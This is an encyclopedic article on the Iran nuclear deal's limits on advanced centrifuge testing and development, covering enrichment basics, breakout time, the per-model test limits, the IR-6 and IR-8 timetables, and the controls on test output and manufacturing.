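# Limits on advanced centrifuge testing and development in the Iran nuclear deal

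## Centrifuges, test cascades and the 2015 deal

The Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was a July 2015 agreement under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The best-known limits covered how many centrifuges Iran could run, how far it could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep. Less familiar rules restricted, for roughly a decade, which better centrifuges Iran could test, in what numbers and under what conditions. These rules were meant to slow its progress toward machines several times as productive as the ones it relied on. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

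### What a centrifuge does

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually to 3 to 5 percent for power reactor fuel and 90 percent or more for weapon-grade uranium.

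The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them using their small difference in mass. In a gas centrifuge, a cylinder called the rotor spins uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a gaseous uranium compound, at very high speed. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and two streams leave the machine, one slightly richer in uranium-235 than the original gas and one slightly poorer. According to the Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges*, an explainer for general readers, any centrifuge can enrich uranium to the low level that reactors need or the high level that weapons need.

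A centrifuge's maximum separating capacity increases with the length of its rotor and increases steeply with the rotor's speed, but longer or faster rotors are also harder to keep intact. Voûte and Lincy (2021), in *Beyond the IR-1*, a technical history of Iran's models, point out that long, fast machines tear themselves apart unless they are designed and engineered very precisely. Longer machines also need bellows, which are flexible joints between the rotor tubes, and Iran has had trouble with these too.

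Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). The number of SWU a job takes depends on how much uranium goes in, how rich it is at the start and how rich it has to be at the end. It does not depend on the technology, so engineers can use SWU to compare different machines. A centrifuge's output is the number of SWU it delivers in a year. Iran's basic model, the IR-1, delivers a little under one. By a common rule of thumb, producing enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes around 5,000 SWU, or about a year's work for 5,000 IR-1s.

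### Cascades and breakout time

A single centrifuge enriches only a small amount of uranium, and only slightly, so operators pipe machines together into a cascade. Connecting them in series raises the enrichment. A nuclear engineer at Georgia Tech describes each machine as producing slightly richer gas and feeding it to its neighbour. Connecting them in parallel lets more gas through at each step. A typical Iranian cascade has 164 machines. *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021), from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows the programme closely, uses the term "production-scale" for cascades of about 160 to 170 machines. Test cascades are smaller, with about 10 machines in a small one and about 20 to 30 in an intermediate one.

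A centrifuge does less enrichment work in a large cascade than on its own, and even on its own it does less than its designers calculate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) puts the average output per centrifuge in a production-scale cascade at about 80 percent of the theoretical value. A published output figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it comes from a calculation, a single machine or a full cascade. Much public disagreement over Iran's centrifuges comes from confusing these three kinds of figure.

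Negotiators judged Iran's whole enrichment capacity by its breakout time. The Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2024), a Harvard guide written for Congress's debate over accepting the deal, defines this as the time Iran would need to produce one "significant quantity" of weapon-grade uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspected Iran's nuclear sites, sets that quantity at 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Breakout time excludes the further time needed to turn the material into a weapon. Before the deal, the estimate was two to three months, assuming Iran used every installed centrifuge and all its low-enriched uranium.

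Breakout time is a rough estimate because it depends on the enrichment capacity available (measured in separative work units, or SWU), how much partly enriched uranium is already in store, which saves much of the work, and how smoothly the operators can switch to weapon-grade production. Iran had never practised that last step, and the Belfer Center's contributors thought it could not be confident of calculating its own breakout time precisely. They also thought a breakout at declared sites was unlikely because inspectors would notice quickly. Better centrifuges also matter for a secret plant, which would need fewer of them and could fit in a smaller building.

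### From computer model to production cascade

A new centrifuge begins as a computer model. Designers use the model to calculate a theoretical output, assuming that a workshop can make the parts as drawn and that the rotor will survive at the intended speed. This theoretical output tends to be the first figure made public.

Mechanical testing checks that assumption. Engineers spin a prototype without uranium to find out whether it is well balanced, whether it reaches its working speed and how long it stays there. These tests don't measure how well the machine separates isotopes or how its internal parts withstand UF6, which is highly corrosive, so engineers must also run it with the gas. Running a single machine on uranium gives developers their first measured output, which they can compare with the simulation behind the design. *Centrifuge Science Section*, the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory's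 account of its own centrifuge work, lists gas tests of individual machines and of test cascades as the way to "discover nuances of centrifuge performance" and to make sure that machines meet their targets.

A single centrifuge may perform well by luck, but a small cascade needs about ten copies to perform alike, so it tests the manufacturing as much as the design. The machines in a cascade also feed one another, so a fault in one disturbs its neighbours. After reviewing Iran's record, the Institute for Science and International Security judged in its 2021 survey that the step from single machines to small cascades "appears critical".

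Larger groups of centrifuges let engineers test control of the gas flow through more stages and see failures sooner. Suppose that 1 percent of machines of a new model break down each month (an invented figure). With 10 machines, engineers would wait ten months, on average, to see one failure. With 30, they would wait a little over three months. A cascade of 164 would average more than one failure a month, giving them a steady supply of broken machines to learn from. A design weakness that causes failures slowly can therefore go unnoticed in a small cascade for a long time. Only a production-scale cascade shows the average output a plant can count on, breakages included, and whether the factory can make good machines by the hundred. Even at that scale, output can fall well short of the theoretical value. When Iran later ran its IR-6 in large numbers, Albright and Burkhard (2022) found in *The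 IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development* that it reached about half that value.

### Iran's testing before 2015

Iran sometimes took the steps quickly. Its IR-1 is based on a Pakistani design that it got through the smuggling network of the metallurgist A.Q. Khan, and it first tested a centrifuge successfully in the late 1990s. According to Voûte and Lincy, engineers tested single machines at the Kalaye Electric Workshop through 2003, then moved the work to the Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant (PFEP), the above-ground test site at Natanz. In February 2006 they were running cascades of 10 and 20 machines there. They completed the first 164-machine cascade in March and produced enriched uranium with it in April. By November 2007 Iran had 18 cascades working in the much larger underground plant next door, the Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP).

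The IR-1 went from small cascades to a production-scale one in about a month, and the resulting machine was poor. Iran first claimed an output of 2 to 3 SWU a year, but the Iran Primer puts the actual figure at 0.8. Outside estimates also fell over the years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flight Testing a Centrifuge* distinguishes successive estimates of what the IR-1 should produce from calculations based on what IAEA inspectors recorded at the plant. The calculations are the better guide. It is unclear whether more patient testing would have produced a better IR-1, since the design was old and Iran faced growing trade restrictions.

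The second generation took longer. In early 2009, Iran began testing single IR-2m and IR-4 machines, then small cascades of both. It announced production-scale test cascades in January 2011 and had a full set of 164 IR-2m machines in the pilot plant that October. It began installing the IR-2m in the main underground plant in February 2013, roughly four years after the first small cascade, although it had received the design's forerunner from Pakistan. By August it had installed six cascades there, about 1,000 machines, but did not enrich uranium with them. The IR-4 took longer still. Inspectors did not count a full 164 in the pilot plant until November 2013, and the Institute for Science and International Security reported in 2016 that the model "has not worked well" and had a bellows prone to cracking.

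Two later designs, the IR-6 and the IR-8, mattered most to the negotiators. Iran told the IAEA in February 2012 that it would install the IR-6. A year later it was intermittently feeding uranium into single machines, and by August 2013 it was running small cascades. The IR-8 was much less developed. Iran announced it in early December 2013 and within two weeks had put an empty casing in the pilot plant. When inspectors looked in October 2014, the casing held a rotor but still lacked parts to connect it. Voûte and Lincy suspect that Iran wanted the IR-8 covered by the interim agreement it had reached with the six powers in November 2013. According to the Arms Control Association, that agreement required Iran to limit the number and type of its operating centrifuges to those operating on 20 January 2014. Iran may therefore have seen value in installing even an empty casing before that date.

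The table below lists the main centrifuge models as of January 2016, when the deal took effect. The outputs come from a 2016 report by the Institute for Science and International Security, which got the figures for the advanced models largely from officials who knew the machines. They are the best public figures for the period, though the measurements behind them have not been published.

| Model | Output (SWU a year) | Kind of figure | Furthest stage by January 2016 |
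|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.9 to 1.0 | Average in production | Production since 2006 |
| IR-2m | 3.7 | Average in a production-scale cascade | 164-machine test cascade; about 1,000 more installed in the main plant but not used |
| IR-4 | 3.8 | Average in a production-scale cascade | 164-machine test cascade |
| IR-6 | 8.1 in theory, 6.8 achieved | Calculation; single machines and small cascades | Small cascades |
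| IR-8 | 16.2 in theory | Calculation only | Not yet tested with uranium |

Three more models appear in the deal: the IR-5, the IR-6s (a shorter version of the IR-6) and the IR-7. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), Iran fed uranium into the IR-5 and IR-6s in 2013, but not into the IR-7 until 2019.

Iranian officials have quoted higher figures, 10 SWU for the IR-6 and 20 to 24 for the IR-8. Different units may explain some of the gap. Separative work is normally measured in kilograms of uranium, but it can also be measured in kilograms of UF6, which makes every number 1.47 times as large. Iran Watch thinks Iranian statements may use UF6. The converted figures fit the Iranian ones fairly well, since 6.8 for the IR-6 becomes 10.0 and 16.2 for the IR-8 becomes 23.8. The conversion does not explain the early claims for the IR-1, because that machine's output would still be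 only about 1.2.

### Why a count of machines is not enough

As the table shows, limiting only the number of centrifuges does not cap a plant's yearly output, which is that number multiplied by the SWU each machine delivers per year. The deal allowed Iran to use 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment. If all were IR-1s, at about 1 SWU each, they would yield about 5,060 SWU a year. The same number of IR-2m machines, at 3.7 SWU each, would yield about 18,700. This is about what the 18,472 IR-1s installed at all of Iran's sites in November 2013, before the interim agreement, would have produced. Replacing the permitted IR-1s with IR-2ms, which Iran had already tested, would therefore offset the entire reduction in the number of centrifuges.

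Breakout time falls roughly in proportion as output per centrifuge rises. If 5,060 IR-1s correspond to a breakout time of twelve months, the same number of IR-2m machines corresponds to a little over three months, and the same number of IR-6s, at 6.5 SWU each (80 percent of the theoretical value), to less than two. The Institute for Science and International Security used the same straight-line scaling for its own projections but conceded that it may make breakout look faster than it would be. The scaling also ignores any change in the stock of enriched uranium. The exact number of months is therefore uncertain, but for a given stock, any gain in output per machine makes a fixed cap on the number of machines less restrictive.

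A country could shorten its breakout time without using its whole allowance. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, calculated in FDD's *Ensuring Iran’s Enrichment R&D is for Peaceful Purposes* (2017) that a demonstration plant of 1,000 IR-8s would have a capacity of 16,000 SWU a year, three times that of the 5,060 IR-1s, and would cut breakout time to three or four months. He assumed that each IR-8 would produce its maximum output of 16 SWU a year, which no one had yet measured. At the 13 SWU that the Institute for Science and International Security thought plausible for a production-scale cascade, the plant would still have two and a half times the capacity of the IR-1s.

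One remedy is to write the cap in SWU. While the deal was still being negotiated, Heinonen and Henderson urged that it specify the total enrichment capacity of Iran's installed centrifuges. Another remedy is to specify the model as well as the number, which is mainly what the negotiators did. They allowed Iran 5,060 IR-1s, so it could not fill the allowance with better models. They also closed off the slower route of improving the IR-1 itself by requiring Iran and the IAEA to agree on a way to measure its performance. On the Belfer Center's reading, this meant that any significant gain would put Iran over the cap.

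Although the allowance was tied to the weakest machine, Iran's research still needed limits because the cap would eventually end, and Iran could abandon it sooner. A country that has fully tested a better model can start building it in quantity at once, while one that has only a simulation needs years more work. The same head start would apply at a secret plant, which a cap on declared machines would not cover. While the interim agreement was in force, the Los Angeles Times (2014) quoted David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector whom American administrations often consulted, as saying that centrifuge research "has to be addressed much more aggressively" in the final deal.

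### The deal in outline

Iran concluded the deal in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council endorsed it, and it took full effect on 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out the first steps and the other parties lifted sanctions in return. Annex I sets out Iran's nuclear commitments. Its central limit on capacity, according to the text in the Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015), was that Iran would keep no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, in no more than 30 cascades, at the main Natanz plant for ten years. For fifteen years Iran would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, hold no more than 300 kilograms of UF6 at that level (or the equivalent in other forms) and do no enrichment at its other plant, Fordow. These limits were meant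 to lengthen breakout time to about a year for the first decade. That estimate assumed that the surplus machines stayed in storage at Natanz, where Iran kept them intact under IAEA monitoring. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that breakout time would fall to seven months if Iran put its stored IR-2m machines back to work.

The limits on research had their own section in Annex I, separate from the cap on capacity. Under the cap, Iran could use only IR-1s to produce enriched uranium. The research section governed which other models it could spin, which it could feed with uranium and how many of each it could join together, provided it kept no enriched uranium from the tests. Iran could still design new centrifuges on a computer, but for ten years it needed approval from the Joint Commission, made up of the deal's parties, to build a prototype. It also had to give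 up its most informative tests, which used two 164-machine cascades, one of IR-2m and one of IR-4 machines. Both cascades had to be moved from the pilot plant to storage, and for the next ten years Iran could feed uranium to no more than about 30 advanced machines in any one test cascade.

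## What Iran could test in the first ten years

In March 2015, when negotiators had almost agreed on the outline of a deal, the limits on centrifuge research were the main technical question still open, according to an official at the talks quoted in Arms Control Today's *Iran, P5+1 Said to Be Close to Deal* (2015). Iran wanted to keep developing centrifuges until it had one good enough for a commercial plant. Its critics wanted the work halted, or at least a ceiling on what each machine could produce. The negotiators agreed to let Iran test its best designs, but only a few machines at a time and on a slow timetable.

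### The argument over research

Iran's civilian case rested on its power reactor at Bushehr, which ran on Russian fuel under a contract due to end in 2021. *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program*, a proposal by Glaser, Mian and colleagues from the summer of 2014, estimated that fuelling the reactor domestically would take about 100,000 SWU a year. Iran would need at least 100,000 IR-1s to do this, but the two centrifuge halls at Natanz had room for 50,000. With machines that each deliver 10 SWU a year, roughly the minimum in modern commercial plants, it would need 10,000. *The Lausanne Framework and a Final Nuclear Deal with Iran* (2015), in which the Arms Control Association argued for the deal, called Iran's wish to move beyond the IR-1 "justifiable" on these grounds.

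The Institute for Science and International Security's *Centrifuge Research and Development Limitations on Iran* (2014) rejected the economic argument. The Institute argued that a large research programme would be a waste of money because Iran could not compete with exporters such as Russia or the European consortium Urenco for decades, if ever. It worried more about a secret plant. At the time Iran had about 18,000 IR-1s, which could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about two months. If the IR-8 was really 16 times as productive as the IR-1, 1,125 of them could do the same. They would also need a smaller plant and fewer parts from abroad, so inspectors and intelligence agencies would have less to notice.

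Officials from the six powers also told Arms Control Today that Iran might stockpile advanced centrifuges during the deal and turn quickly to a weapons programme when the limits ended.

The Institute for Science and International Security proposed that, for as long as the agreement lasted, Iran should work only on machines about as capable as the IR-2m. A limit on output would be hard to define without ambiguity, and Iran might treat the measurements as secret. The Institute therefore started by limiting rotor speed to 500 metres per second and effective rotor length to 1.2 metres, since output depends on both. By its formula, a machine at both limits would have a theoretical maximum output of 6.8 SWU a year, a figure that could replace or supplement the physical limits.

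The Institute's proposal would also have limited test cascades of better centrifuges to 11 or 12 percent of the size of a production cascade. That was similar to the ratio for the IR-1, which Iran had typically tested in cascades of 20 or fewer machines, against 164 to 174 in a production cascade. Iran would also have to declare all its centrifuge research sites, including those that used no uranium, and the parties could adjust the limits by mutual agreement.

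Judging by the theoretical outputs the Institute published in 2016, this ceiling would have excluded the IR-6 (8.1 SWU) and the IR-8 (16.2 SWU) but allowed the IR-2m and IR-4, which were both a little below 5. The deal did nearly the opposite, requiring Iran to dismantle its large IR-2m and IR-4 cascades but letting it continue developing the IR-6 and IR-8.

Glaser and colleagues would have allowed Iran to do much more. Under their plan, it would replace its IR-1s with the IR-2ms it had already installed, continue its research, and even make parts for a later generation of machines, provided that it left them unassembled under IAEA supervision. They estimated that Iran would need at least six months to assemble and balance a thousand of these later machines and connect the pipes, while inspectors would quickly see parts being removed from storage. This addresses the risk from stockpiled machines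 but doesn't limit what Iran could learn from its research. They accepted that better centrifuges would make a secret plant smaller, and saw multinational ownership of enrichment plants as the long-term answer.

The American position softened during the talks. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Assessing the Iran Deal* (2015), a comparison chart from a Washington think tank, lists the administration's earlier position on centrifuge research as "temporary suspension". In the framework agreement reached in Lausanne on 2 April 2015, this became "limited" research for ten years.

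The parties described that framework differently. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* said Iran would do limited research on a schedule agreed to by the six powers and would not use advanced machines to produce enriched uranium for at least ten years. The Iranian foreign ministry's version, in the Belfer Center's *Translation of Iranian Fact Sheet on the Nuclear Negotiations*, said Iran would continue the "initiation and completion phases" of research on the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8 during the same ten years. A French account, compared with the other two in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *What's the Deal?*, named the same four models and added that Iran could enrich uranium with IR-2m and IR-4 machines after twelve years.

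Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister and lead negotiator, did not endorse the American summary. Davenport (2015) reports in *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal* that he stressed Iran's freedom to keep testing advanced machines. A few days later, he and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, privately briefed members of parliament. According to an Iranian news agency report relayed by BICOM, a British group that follows Israel and the region, they said Iran would feed uranium gas into its latest centrifuges as soon as a deal took effect.

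The accounts conflicted less than they seemed to on this point, since "limited" and "continued" research can both describe the same timetable. "Completion" was harder to defend. In a February 2014 interview, which Glaser and colleagues quote, Salehi said that Iran develops a centrifuge by testing one machine, then two together, then 10, 20, 50 and finally 164. The full cascade then has to run for "probably two years" before mass production. The final deal stopped this sequence at 30 machines. The promise to parliament was also hard to defend if it meant the IR-8, the newest model, since Iran's long-term plan called for a year of mechanical tests before that machine received any uranium.

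### The limits on each model

Paragraphs 32 to 43 of the official text, the European External Action Service's *Annex I*, set out the research rules. Iran could build, or test with or without uranium, only the centrifuges named in the deal. These were the IR-1 and seven advanced models. Iran could run mechanical tests on up to two single machines of each advanced model, but only four of the seven models could receive uranium.

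| Model | Tests with uranium, January 2016 to July 2024 | Tests with uranium, July 2024 to January 2026 | Mechanical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-2m | None | None | Up to 2 machines |
| IR-4 | One machine and a cascade of up to 10 | Same | Up to 2 machines |
| IR-5 | One machine | Same | Up to 2 machines |
| IR-6 | Single machines, then small and intermediate cascades | Up to 30 machines | Up to 2 machines |
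| IR-6s | None | None | Up to 2 machines |
| IR-7 | None | None | Up to 2 machines |
| IR-8 | Single machines, then small and intermediate cascades | Up to 30 machines | Up to 2 machines |

The IR-2m and IR-4 were the advanced models closest to production, and the negotiators restricted them most. Iran could run its two 164-machine cascades of these machines until the deal took effect, to finish "the necessary tests". It then had to move the machines to a hall in the underground plant, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. *Uranium*, the enrichment chapter of the Belfer Center guide, explains that this kept Iran from experimenting with production-scale cascades of any advanced centrifuge for ten years.

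According to *Uranium*, Iran was testing nearly 400 advanced centrifuges in its pilot plant before the deal. In the deal's first years, it could run about two dozen on uranium: 11 IR-4s, one IR-5, roughly 10 IR-6s and, from the second year, one IR-8.

Iran kept its IR-2m centrifuges, though, and whatever it had learned from operating them in large test cascades since 2011. Albright (2015) warned the US Senate in the last weeks of the negotiations that Iran could reinstall about 1,000 stored IR-2ms within several months (*Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*). The ten-year rule against running IR-2ms with uranium therefore held back further improvement of the machine much more than its use.

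Iran still had to fix the IR-4's bellows, which were cracking. They were made of carbon fibre instead of the usual maraging steel, which is more flexible. The Institute for Science and International Security thought the problem was one reason Iran wanted to keep running at least a few IR-4s. Ten machines are enough to test a new bellows and see whether it cracks early, but they give only a rough idea of the failure rate in a plant with thousands.

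Iran could test a single IR-5, which was enough to measure the model's output but not to try it in a cascade. It could run the IR-6s and IR-7 only without uranium. This was a step back for the IR-6s, which Iran had already run on uranium. Until 2026, Iran could only calculate the IR-7's output, not measure it.

### The timetable for the IR-6 and IR-8

Iran accepted a staged timetable for testing its two most productive designs. Annex I required it to go from single machines to small and then intermediate cascades "in a logical sequence", and allowed up to 30 machines of each model from a year and a half before the end of year 10. The annex did not specify how long each stage should last. The numbers of machines and the durations were in Iran's long-term plan, which was confidential until the press obtained it in 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security then published its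 wording.

Under the plan, Iran would test "roughly 10" IR-6s with uranium and then "roughly 20", for approximately equal periods. For the IR-8, Iran would start with a year of mechanical tests on single machines. It would then test one machine with uranium, then three, then roughly 10, then roughly 20, again for approximately equal periods. Both sequences were in a section of the plan covering the first eight and a half years.

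The plan gave no calendar dates, but they can be calculated from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016. Eight and a half years from that day is mid-July 2024. Dividing that period in half gives each IR-6 stage four years and three months, so the step to roughly 20 machines falls in April 2020. For the IR-8, subtracting the year of mechanical tests leaves seven and a half years, or four equal stages of 22 and a half months.

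| From | IR-6 machines on uranium | IR-8 machines on uranium |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Roughly 10 | None |
| January 2017 | Roughly 10 | 1 |
| December 2018 | Roughly 10 | 3 |
| April 2020 | Roughly 20 | 3 |
| October 2020 | Roughly 20 | Roughly 10 |
| September 2022 | Roughly 20 | Roughly 20 |
| July 2024 | Up to 30 | Up to 30 |

Year 10 ended in January 2026. (The Institute's own report places each year of the deal about a year too late.)

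Other readings of "approximately equal" are possible, because the phrase makes the stages similar in length without saying how long they must be. Iran could have argued that four one-year stages would also satisfy it, which would have brought roughly 20 IR-8s into operation in January 2020 instead of September 2022. Spreading the stages over the whole period fits the plan better, because the plan assigns the sequence to the period up to year eight and a half, and the sequence was meant to keep the pace slow. "Roughly" was also imprecise, and a dispute over what "roughly 10" allowed began soon after the deal took effect.

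The timetable was meant to keep Iran from finishing a better centrifuge while the cap on its production plant was in force. Without the timetable, Iran might have moved as fast as it had with the IR-2m, which went from small test cascades to a full set of 164 machines in less than three years. The IR-6 had reached small cascades by August 2013, but under the deal it would still be limited to 30 machines more than twelve years later.

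Testing can also be measured in machine-years, the number of machines multiplied by the years they run. Based on the dates in the table, Iran's IR-6 cascades would accumulate about 170 machine-years on uranium by January 2026, and its IR-8s about 110. One production-scale cascade of 164 machines would reach the IR-6 total in just over a year and the IR-8 total in eight months. Running such a cascade for two years, the final trial Salehi described as normal, would yield 328 machine-years, about twice what a decade of permitted testing would give the IR-6 and three times what it would give the IR-8.

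Machine-year totals are a fair guide to how much Iran could learn about breakdown rates and mass production, but they poorly reflect how much it could improve the design. Twenty machines that run for four years can develop slow kinds of wear that a large cascade would not show in its first year. Engineers who can't add machines can still change the ones they have, run them again and compare the results. The totals also leave out the single IR-6s that Iran could test alongside its cascades.

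The limit of 30 machines was also looser for the IR-8 than for the IR-6. A more powerful centrifuge may need fewer stages to reach a given enrichment, and so fewer machines in a cascade. For the years after the first ten, the plan sets a full-scale test cascade at up to 150 IR-6s but only up to 84 IR-8s. Thirty machines are therefore a fifth of a full IR-6 cascade and more than a third of a full IR-8 cascade. The ratio that the Institute for Science and International Security proposed in 2014 would have limited Iran to about 18 IR-6s and 10 IR-8s.

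The main objection from Albright, who heads the Institute, was that the framework did not ban research on the IR-6 and IR-8. He thought this would let Iran deploy both models after year 13, and the only reassurance he had heard was that some negotiators expected Iran to have trouble making them work. *Uranium* also described it as uncertain whether Iran could reach its goals for the two models, and the Institute acknowledged in 2016 that they might work badly, as the IR-1 had. But if the IR-6 had faults that testing ten or twenty machines would reveal, the deal gave Iran years to find and fix them. The deal protected the other parties mainly against problems that appear only when a model is run in large numbers.

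### Test sites and new designs

The rules on where Iran could test lasted longer than the rules on what it could test. For fifteen years, Iran had to conduct all tests with uranium at the pilot plant at Natanz, and all mechanical tests either there or at the Tehran Research Centre. Annex I also banned enrichment research at Fordow, Iran's other enrichment plant, for the same period. The main benefit was to inspectors. If they found a centrifuge running in some other building, its presence there would be a violation whatever its model or purpose, although the rules did not help them find such a building.

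Iran had to alter the pilot plant itself as well as remove machines from it. The plant had six lines, each with room for a cascade. Two already had pipework for single machines and for small and intermediate cascades, and Iran could keep using them. It had to convert two more to the same layout, removing the pipes needed for full-scale tests. The remaining two held production-scale cascades of IR-1s. Iran had to remove the pipework, instruments and power equipment from one and leave the space empty until its research programme needed it. It had to remove the rotors and control systems from the other and fill the pipes with epoxy resin.

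These changes meant that Iran could not resume large tests simply by bringing machines back from storage. Engineers would first have to rebuild the pipework, in a building that inspectors could visit every day. Iran had built the original lines and could rebuild them, but the work would take time, so the main benefit of the conversion was warning of a return to large tests.

Iran could keep designing new types of centrifuge with computer models and simulations, including at universities, but it had to make a full presentation to the Joint Commission and get the Commission's approval before taking a design "to a prototype stage for mechanical testing" within the ten years. Annex I set no criteria for the Commission's decision. A separate paragraph limited Iran's research on separating uranium isotopes to gas centrifuges for ten years, which ruled out other methods such as lasers.

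The approval rule applied once Iran wanted to turn a design into a prototype, so Iran could reach year 10 with a finished design for a better centrifuge without knowing whether the machine would hold together. Leaving simulation unrestricted was also practical, because a ban would have been very hard to check. Inspectors can count centrifuge prototypes, but calculations can be done on any adequate computer.

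How much the closed list restricted Iran depended on which centrifuges it included. The list included the IR-8, which had not yet been tested with uranium, so Iran had a decade's worth of development to do without inventing anything new. If the list had covered only models that had already enriched uranium, Iran would have had to ask the Joint Commission before continuing work on the IR-8, its most ambitious design.

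### Faster rotors in permitted models

The Institute for Science and International Security noted that neither the plan nor the public text seemed to forbid Iran from improving the performance of a centrifuge it was allowed to test by raising its rotor speed. The IR-4 was the obvious candidate because Iran could run it on uranium and measure the result. Any improvement would also apply to the IR-2m, which Iran could only test without uranium.

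Raising the IR-4's average output in a production-scale cascade from 3.8 to 5 SWU a year would be a gain of almost a third, without a new model or more machines. The Institute called gains of this kind "a difficult but achievable goal" but elsewhere said it was unclear whether Iran could manage them. Probably no one outside the programme knew more than that. Iran also had a reason to try, because the plan would later set the permitted number of IR-2ms and IR-4s partly by their measured output, and that number would fall as output rose to 5 SWU but no further above that level.

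Faster rotors would probably have required better materials and equipment from abroad, and Iran needed approval through the deal's procurement channel for some of these. Annex I called for a template describing each of the eight centrifuge types to be agreed by Implementation Day, but did not include the template or say which features it would record. If it recorded rotor speed, a much faster IR-4 might have counted as a new model and needed the Joint Commission's approval. Otherwise, Iran could improve the centrifuge and still call it an IR-4. The 2014 proposal's limit of 500 metres per second would have capped rotor speed whatever Iran called the machine.

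## Controls on test output and centrifuge manufacturing

A centrifuge tested with uranium enriches it, so the permitted tests could have given Iran some extra enriched uranium. The workshops that supplied the tests could also have built up a reserve of advanced machines. The negotiators tried to prevent both by controlling the output of the test cascades and what the workshops could make.

### Following uranium through a test

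In a typical test, engineers feed UF6 made from natural uranium into the machine or cascade. It leaves in two streams, the product, which is richer in uranium-235, and the tails, which are poorer in it. The engineers measure the flow of each stream and analyse samples to find its uranium-235 content. A production plant would then collect the streams in separate cylinders, but in tests under the deal, pipework recombined them.

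Mixing the streams undoes the enrichment, because together they contain all the uranium that went in. The table uses invented figures to show what happens to one kilogram of uranium during a test.

| Stream | Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 1,000 g | 0.711% | 7.11 g |
| Product | 400 g | 0.900% | 3.60 g |
| Tails | 600 g | 0.585% | 3.51 g |
| Recombined | 1,000 g | 0.711% | 7.11 g |

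The engineers can still calculate the machine's output from their measurements. The standard method gives each kilogram of uranium a value, V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x), where x is the share of uranium-235. The separative work is the total value of the product and tails minus the total value of the feed, which is about 0.023 SWU in this example. If a single machine took 30 hours to do this work, its output is about 6.7 SWU a year, close to what Iran had achieved with the IR-6.

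Annex I, as published by the European External Action Service (EEAS), committed Iran to doing its enrichment research "in a manner that does not accumulate enriched uranium". For ten years, Iran also had to recombine the enriched and depleted streams from its IR-6 and IR-8 cascades so that no one could draw off either one. It had to do this with welded pipes at the main withdrawal headers, the large pipes that carry gas away from the cascades, and the IAEA would verify the arrangement. Cutting and rewelding a pipe is slower and harder to hide than opening and closing a valve between inspections. The IR-4 cascade and the single machines were subject only to the general rule against accumulating enriched uranium.

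The amount of enriched uranium at stake was modest. From July 2024, Iran could have run up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s on uranium. At 6.5 SWU a year per IR-6 and 13 per IR-8, their combined capacity would have been 585 SWU a year, about 12 percent of the capacity of the 5,060 permitted IR-1s. Any enriched uranium they produced would also have counted toward the 300-kilogram limit on Iran's total stock. The rule's main benefit was probably that inspectors did not have to argue over whether a cascade was testing or producing, because Iran was breaking the deal if it collected the product separately.

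Iran could also drop the rule quickly. According to the IAEA's *September 2019 Board Report* (2019), Iran wrote to the agency on 8 September that it would collect product and tails separately in four test lines. Inspectors found the same day that it had already changed the connections in two of them. The test lines then became a minor source of enriched uranium. According to Iran's estimates in the IAEA's quarterly report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), three test lines with about 200 machines produced 238 kilograms of UF6 enriched to up to 2 percent over three months in early 2023, while the main plant produced 1,219 kilograms enriched to up to 5 percent.

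Recombining the streams doesn't restrict what engineers can learn. According to an IAEA report quoted by Crisis Group, Iran fed uranium enriched to up to 20 percent, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent, into a single IR-6 and recombined the streams. The test added nothing to Iran's stock, but it could show how an IR-6 performs with uranium enriched to that level.

The deal's parties allowed Iran to keep some of its test results private. Their procedure for measuring cascades of IR-2ms and IR-4s is in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l'Agence* (2017), a set of Joint Commission decisions that the agency circulated to its members. Iran holds the gas flow steady for nine hours, then collects everything that leaves the cascade over the next three. Iran and the IAEA weigh the product and tails, and each analyses half of the samples. They repeat the measurement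 with the feed rate 15 percent higher and 15 percent lower, then repeat the whole set. The procedure was mainly used to set the number of machines Iran could install after year 10, but Iran would also measure a small IR-4 cascade in the six months before year 10. It would not have to report that result to the IAEA or the Joint Commission. Annex I did not require an agreed procedure for the IR-6 or IR-8, the two models with the highest output.

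### Centrifuges without rotors

Under Annex I, Iran could make centrifuges, rotors and other components only as needed for the permitted plant and research. A dispute later arose over how many spare rotors the research needed.

Iran would first replace broken IR-1s one for one with surplus machines from storage, after the IAEA had confirmed each failure. If the stock fell to 500, Iran could make new IR-1s, but no faster than the average monthly rate of breakdowns and only enough to keep the stock at or below 500. The stock was unlikely to fall that far. Iran had 18,472 IR-1s installed in late 2013, and the deal let it keep 5,060 in place at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow, which left about 12,000 spares. To use up all but 500 of them in ten years, Iran would have had to lose about 100 machines a month, or 2 percent of those running at Natanz.

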